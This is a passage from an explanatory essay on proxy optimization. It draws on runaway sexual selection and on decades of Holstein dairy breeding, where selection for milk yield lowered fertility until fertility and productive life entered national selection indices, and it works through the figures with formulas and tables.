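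The same feedback can occur without female choice. Moore and colleagues model males that fight over mates and back down from rivals with larger signals, such as horns. If signal size is genetically linked to body size, selection for larger horns also produces larger and more dangerous rivals, which makes scaring them off even more useful. In their example, horns and bodies settle at a stable size when the genetic covariance between them is 0.4 but run away when it is 0.8. Horns are a more accurate proxy for size in the runaway case, so accuracy does not prevent a runaway when the thing the proxy measures evolves with it.

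A reward model also changes when developers refit it during training, but the new comparisons come from people or a gold model outside the process and can correct the proxy's errors. In Fisher's process, nothing outside the population corrects the preference, which changes along with the ornament because the same animals inherit both.

Evolution also has no designer whose goal the ornament could defeat. Genes spread through offspring, so a male who dies young after fathering many has succeeded in evolutionary terms. An observer could still treat survival as the true objective, since long tails reduce it. Whether a runaway counts as proxy exploitation therefore depends on what the observer thinks the ornament should have measured.

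## Dairy cattle bred for milk alone, then for an index of traits

Dairy breeders, like peahens, choose which animals reproduce, but breeders' preferences are not passed on through the animals' genes, so they can change what they select for when it causes harm. For decades, US breeders of Holsteins, the country's main dairy breed, selected mostly for milk. They wanted profitable cows, and a profitable cow also has to become pregnant regularly, because cows give milk only after calving. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* (Butler and Moore, 2018) reports that breeders expected better management to make up for any genetic loss of fertility, but that it did not.

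*Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that average milk yield rose 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg a year. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days.

### Two lines under the same management

National figures alone cannot show that selection lowered fertility, because farm management could also have changed over those forty years. From 1964 onwards, the University of Minnesota kept two lines of Holsteins in the same conditions, selecting one for high milk yield and leaving the other unselected. In the selected line, milk yield rose and fertility fell at nearly constant rates, as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected line.

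The comparison rules out management and environment as the main cause of the difference between the lines. Deliberate selection for low fertility is also implausible, since no breeding programme is known to have tried it. But inbreeding may have contributed, because modern Holsteins are more inbred than the unselected line.

Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' DNA and identified 234 regions of the genome that selection had changed. Of these, 125 contained or lay near genes known to affect fertility. Across the whole genome, the effects of DNA markers on milk yield and on pregnancy rate had a correlation of −0.27. Among the changed regions, it was −0.30 in those with known fertility genes and −0.21 in the others. Such a correlation can arise because a single gene affects both traits, or because a gene that raises milk yield lies close to one that lowers fertility, so calves usually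 inherit both.

In Israeli Holsteins, however, Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, found that genetic markers' effects on protein yield were practically unrelated to their effects on conception, even though the two traits had a genetic correlation of −0.38. The evidence that yield and fertility are genetically linked is therefore stronger than the evidence about which genes link them.

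### How selection for milk changes fertility

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility* (VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues, 2004) estimated it at 0.264 for milk yield and 0.037 for days open, the days between calving and the next pregnancy. The genetic correlation between the two traits, which measures how closely their genetic values go together, was 0.38, so cows with genes for higher milk yield tended to take longer to conceive.

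When breeders select on trait 1, the next generation changes by

direct response in trait 1 = i × h₁² × s₁

correlated response in trait 2 = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × s₂

Here i is the selection intensity (how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average), h² is the heritability of each trait, s is the trait's standard deviation among animals, and r is the genetic correlation.

VanRaden and colleagues give a standard deviation of 75 days for a measure equivalent to days open. If parents are one standard deviation above average in milk yield, the next generation's days open increase by about 2.8 days (0.51 × 0.19 × 0.38 × 75).

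Fertility can decline steadily even though days open has low heritability. Cows vary so much in how long they take to conceive that even 3.7% of the variance amounts to a genetic standard deviation of 14 days. Selection for milk also does not depend on the noisy fertility records, so it reduces fertility about as fast as selecting directly for infertility would. If breeders had chosen the cows that took longest to conceive, at the same intensity, days open would have increased by 0.037 × 75, which is also about 2.8 days.

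Farmers would have trouble noticing such a change. In a herd of 100 cows, the average number of days open has a standard error of 7.5 days, almost three times the change in one generation.

The formula also roughly predicts the change over the whole forty years. Milk yield rose by 5,015 kg, which is about 4.8 genetic standard deviations using Weller and colleagues' value of 1,051 kg. Multiplying 4.8 by the genetic correlation and by 14.4 days gives a predicted increase of 26 days open, close to the reported 30. This assumes that all the extra milk came from genetic change. However, VanRaden and colleagues estimated that genetic trends explained only about 40% of the national increase in days open. The Minnesota lines show that selection can lower fertility under constant management, but other changes on farms probably contributed to the national decline.

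### Weighing several traits at once

Breeders can select for several traits by combining them into one score, called a selection index. Hazel (1943), in *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes*, lists what they need to know to set the weights: the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the correlations between traits, both in the animals' records and in their genes. For two traits, the weights b₁ and b₂ solve

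P₁ × b₁ + P₁₂ × b₂ = G₁ × a₁ + G₁₂ × a₂

P₁₂ × b₁ + P₂ × b₂ = G₁₂ × a₁ + G₂ × a₂

The economic values are a₁ and a₂. P₁ and P₂ are the variances of the animals' records, and P₁₂ is their covariance. G₁, G₂ and G₁₂ are the corresponding genetic quantities. These weights maximize the index's correlation with an animal's true genetic worth. Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021) calls this correlation the accuracy of selection.

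Selecting for more traits slows progress on each. If n independent traits are equally valuable and have the same variance and heritability, their sum has a standard deviation √n times that of a single trait, so the same selection intensity produces √n times as much total progress. That progress is split equally among the n traits, so each improves 1/√n as fast as it would if selected alone, which is 71% as fast with two traits and half as fast with four.

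Weller and colleagues' figures allow a worked example with two traits, protein yield and conception status. Conception status is 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to become pregnant. The genetic variances are 752 for protein and 62 for conception status, with a covariance of −82. The variances of the records are 1,664 and 1,163, with a covariance of −39. The 2019 Israeli index gives a kilogram of protein a value of 19.88 and a point of conception status a value of 26. With one record of each trait per cow, Hazel's equations give weights of 7.7 for protein and only 0.24 for conception status.

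The table shows the change in one generation at a selection intensity of 1. An animal's breeding value is its genetic value as a parent. If breeders knew breeding values exactly, the best weights would be the economic values.

| Information | Selection on | Protein (kg) | Conception (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record per cow | Protein only | +18.4 | −2.0 |
| One record per cow | Hazel's index | +18.4 | −2.0 |
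| One record per cow | Records weighted by economic value | +10.8 | 0.0 |
| Exact breeding values | Protein only | +27.4 | −3.0 |
| Exact breeding values | Hazel's index | +25.4 | 0.0 |

With one record per cow, Hazel's index barely protects fertility. A single conception record contains so little genetic information that giving it more weight would lose more in protein than it would gain in fertility. Weighting the records by economic value stops the decline in fertility but reduces progress in protein by 41%. With exact breeding values, stopping the decline reduces that progress by only 7%.

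Breeders can estimate a bull's breeding value more accurately by recording many of his daughters. VanRaden and colleagues note that fertility evaluations become highly reliable only after hundreds of daughters have been recorded. Breeders can now also use DNA markers to evaluate young animals. *Assessment of Genetic and Health Management of Tunisian Holstein Dairy Herds* reports that this helped most with traits of low heritability, such as pregnancy rate.

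At the Israeli values, selecting for protein alone is still profitable. With exact breeding values, it adds 467 points of value per generation, compared with 504 for the index. The loss of fertility cancels only 14% of the value of the extra protein, so selecting for protein alone misses some gain but is not overoptimization. The calculation assumes that each lost point of fertility reduces value by the same amount. If the reduction grows as fertility gets worse, continued selection for protein could eventually lower total value.

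### When fertility entered the indices

Norway included fertility in its national index in 1972. Butler and Moore report that the fertility of Norwegian Red cows stayed fairly constant between 1985 and 2005 while fertility declined globally. Norwegian Reds are a different breed from Holsteins, so the index may not explain the whole difference. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* (Liu, Lund and colleagues, 2017) reports that Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility since 1994. The fertility index of Nordic Holstein bulls has risen by about 1% a year since 2000.

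Other countries acted later. In Ireland, the share of cows that calved after their first insemination fell from 55% in 1990 to 44% in 2001, as farmers brought in North American Holstein genes. Ireland introduced a broader index in 2001, and fertility traits later made up 35% of the index's weight. Israel added conception status in 2000. In the United States, fertility entered the main index, Net Merit, in August 2003 with 7% of the total emphasis (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Changes to Evaluation System*).

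Genetic trends then improved, starting in 2001 in Israel, 2004 in Ireland and the United Kingdom, and 2009 in the United States, according to Weller and colleagues. Norman, Wright and colleagues (2009) give an earlier US date in *Reproductive status of Holstein and Jersey cows in the United States*, reporting that genetic merit for pregnancy rate had been improving since 2002, after earlier declines.

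Weller and colleagues also compared the genetic progress of Israeli cows born from 2008 to 2016 with the progress that selection on the current nine-trait index should produce, scaled to give the same total economic gain. Protein yield rose by 32.5 kg, close to the predicted 33.9 kg, but conception status rose by 1.9 points, compared with a predicted 0.3. The researchers suggest that farmers preferred fertile bulls and that natural selection also favoured fertility.

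Cows can have high milk yields without poor fertility. Butler and Moore describe an Irish experiment with two groups of cows that had similar genetic merit for milk, but one group had good genetic merit for fertility and the other had poor merit. The two groups had similar milk yields. In the group with poor fertility merit, 36% of the recorded fertile periods involved either ovulation without the usual behaviour or the behaviour without ovulation, compared with 2% in the other group.

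### Better genes or better management

Farmers can raise pregnancy rates without any genetic change, for example through timed insemination, which uses hormones to make cows ovulate on a schedule so that workers can inseminate them without waiting for signs of fertility. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* (Consentini, Wiltbank and Sartori, 2021) explains that the pregnancy rate over a 21-day cycle depends on the share of eligible cows inseminated and the share of those inseminations that succeed. If farmers inseminate 50% of eligible cows and 36% of those conceive, the pregnancy rate is 18%. Inseminating 70% raises it to 22%, even if only 32% of those conceive.

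US records show a similar trade-off. Norman and colleagues found that the first insemination of Holsteins came 92 days after calving in 1996 and 85 days after in 2007, while the success rate per insemination fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. They conclude that timed insemination apparently lowered the success rate but shortened the time between calvings.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) compared Holsteins born in 1995 with those born in 2000. The actual pregnancy rate was 1.0 percentage point lower in the later group, but the change in breeding value accounts for only about 0.2 points of that. By then, most of the decline had causes other than genetic change.

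The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which publishes US genetic evaluations, similarly compared Holsteins born in 2015 and 2020. The figures below come from its *2025 Base Change Resources* (2025), with milk converted to kilograms. The environmental column covers everything outside the cows' genes, including management.

| Trait | Actual change | Genetic | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
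| Milk (kg) | +360 | +682 | −322 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate (points) | +0.72 | −0.42 | +1.14 |
| Cow conception rate (points) | +3.2 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Heifer conception rate (points) | +0.75 | +1.88 | −1.13 |

Daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day cycle, rose over these five years only because the cows' environment improved. Its genetic trend was slightly negative again, although the trends for both conception rates were genetically positive.

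Some of the negative trend may come from how CDCB measured the trait. Until August 2026, its formula assumed that farmers waited 50 days after a cow calved before inseminating her. Dairy Herd Management's *The New Math of Merit* (2026) explains that many herds now deliberately wait much longer, and that the revised formula uses each herd's own waiting period. The latest figures in CDCB's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* are a Holstein average of 32.2% and a heritability of 2.9% for the trait.

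In Israel, genetic merit for fertility and actual fertility moved in opposite directions for much longer. Genetic merit for conception status rose by 1.8 points between cows born in 1981 and those born in 2018, while actual conception status fell from 55.6% to 46.5% over almost the same period. Weller and colleagues suggest that changes in management may be the reason. Anyone who looked only at actual fertility would have wrongly concluded that selection was still making it worse.

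### Which traits an index adds

US breeders were already selecting for more than milk volume before fertility entered the index. In 1971, the index placed 52% of its emphasis on milk and 48% on fat, according to Kentucky Cooperative Extension's *Improving the Science behind More Reliable Dairy Cattle Performance Predictions*. The United States began evaluating bulls for protein in 1977. But fat and protein have genetic correlations of 0.33 and 0.32 with days open, so selecting for them also lowers fertility.

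Productive life, which measures how long a cow stays in the herd, entered the index in 1994. Its genetic correlation with days open is −0.59, partly because farmers remove cows that fail to conceive. VanRaden and colleagues found that the genetic decline in Holstein fertility nearly stopped after 1994, nine years before fertility itself entered the index. They suggest that selection for productive life may be the reason.

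We can use their genetic correlations to compare possible indices. The table assumes exact breeding values, a selection intensity of 1 and equal weight on each trait, measured in genetic standard deviations. For an index of milk and fat, for example, the change in days open is 14.4 × (0.38 + 0.33) / √(2 + 2 × 0.44) = 6.0 days.

| Traits in the index | Milk gain, compared with milk alone | Change in days open |
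|---|---|---|
| Milk | 100% | +5.5 |
| Milk and fat | 85% | +6.0 |
| Milk, fat and protein | 87% | +5.8 |
| Milk and an unrelated trait | 71% | +3.9 |
| Milk and productive life | 72% | −2.1 |
| Milk and fewer days open | 56% | −8.0 |

Selecting on an index of milk, fat and protein makes fertility decline slightly faster than selecting on milk alone, even though the index is broader. Adding a trait unrelated to either milk or fertility slows both the decline in fertility and the gain in milk by 29%, so fertility still falls by the same amount for each extra kilogram of milk. Adding productive life reverses the decline, even though the index still does not include fertility directly.

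The harm therefore came from the unfavourable genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility, which had no weight in the index. Without that correlation, selecting for milk alone would have left fertility unchanged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, competition for resources drives down every omitted attribute. Adding fertility, or a trait closely linked to it, to the index mattered more than increasing the number of traits.

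Broader selection seemed to slow change at individual genes. Ma and colleagues found that 35% of DNA markers changed in frequency by at least 10 percentage points in the first twenty years after 1964, but only 10% did in the next twenty. They attribute the slowdown partly to US evaluations adding more traits. One version of the gene DGAT1 greatly increases fat but reduces milk and protein. Its frequency rose from 7% to 29% during the first period, then changed little, apparently because selection for fat favored it while selection for milk and protein worked against it.

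Adding traits to an index can also weaken the protection it gives to traits already included. When USDA (2021) revised Net Merit, the relative weights on daughter pregnancy rate and both conception rates fell because the index included new traits. CDCB's *National dairy genetic index update base change set for April 2025* shows a further cut in the weight on daughter pregnancy rate, from 4.1% to 2.1%. The weights on the conception rates rose, but the total for the three fertility traits fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. CDCB's *Introducing Net Merit 2025* (2025) lists 12 individual traits and five composite scores. One of the individual traits, productive life, gives fertility some indirect protection.
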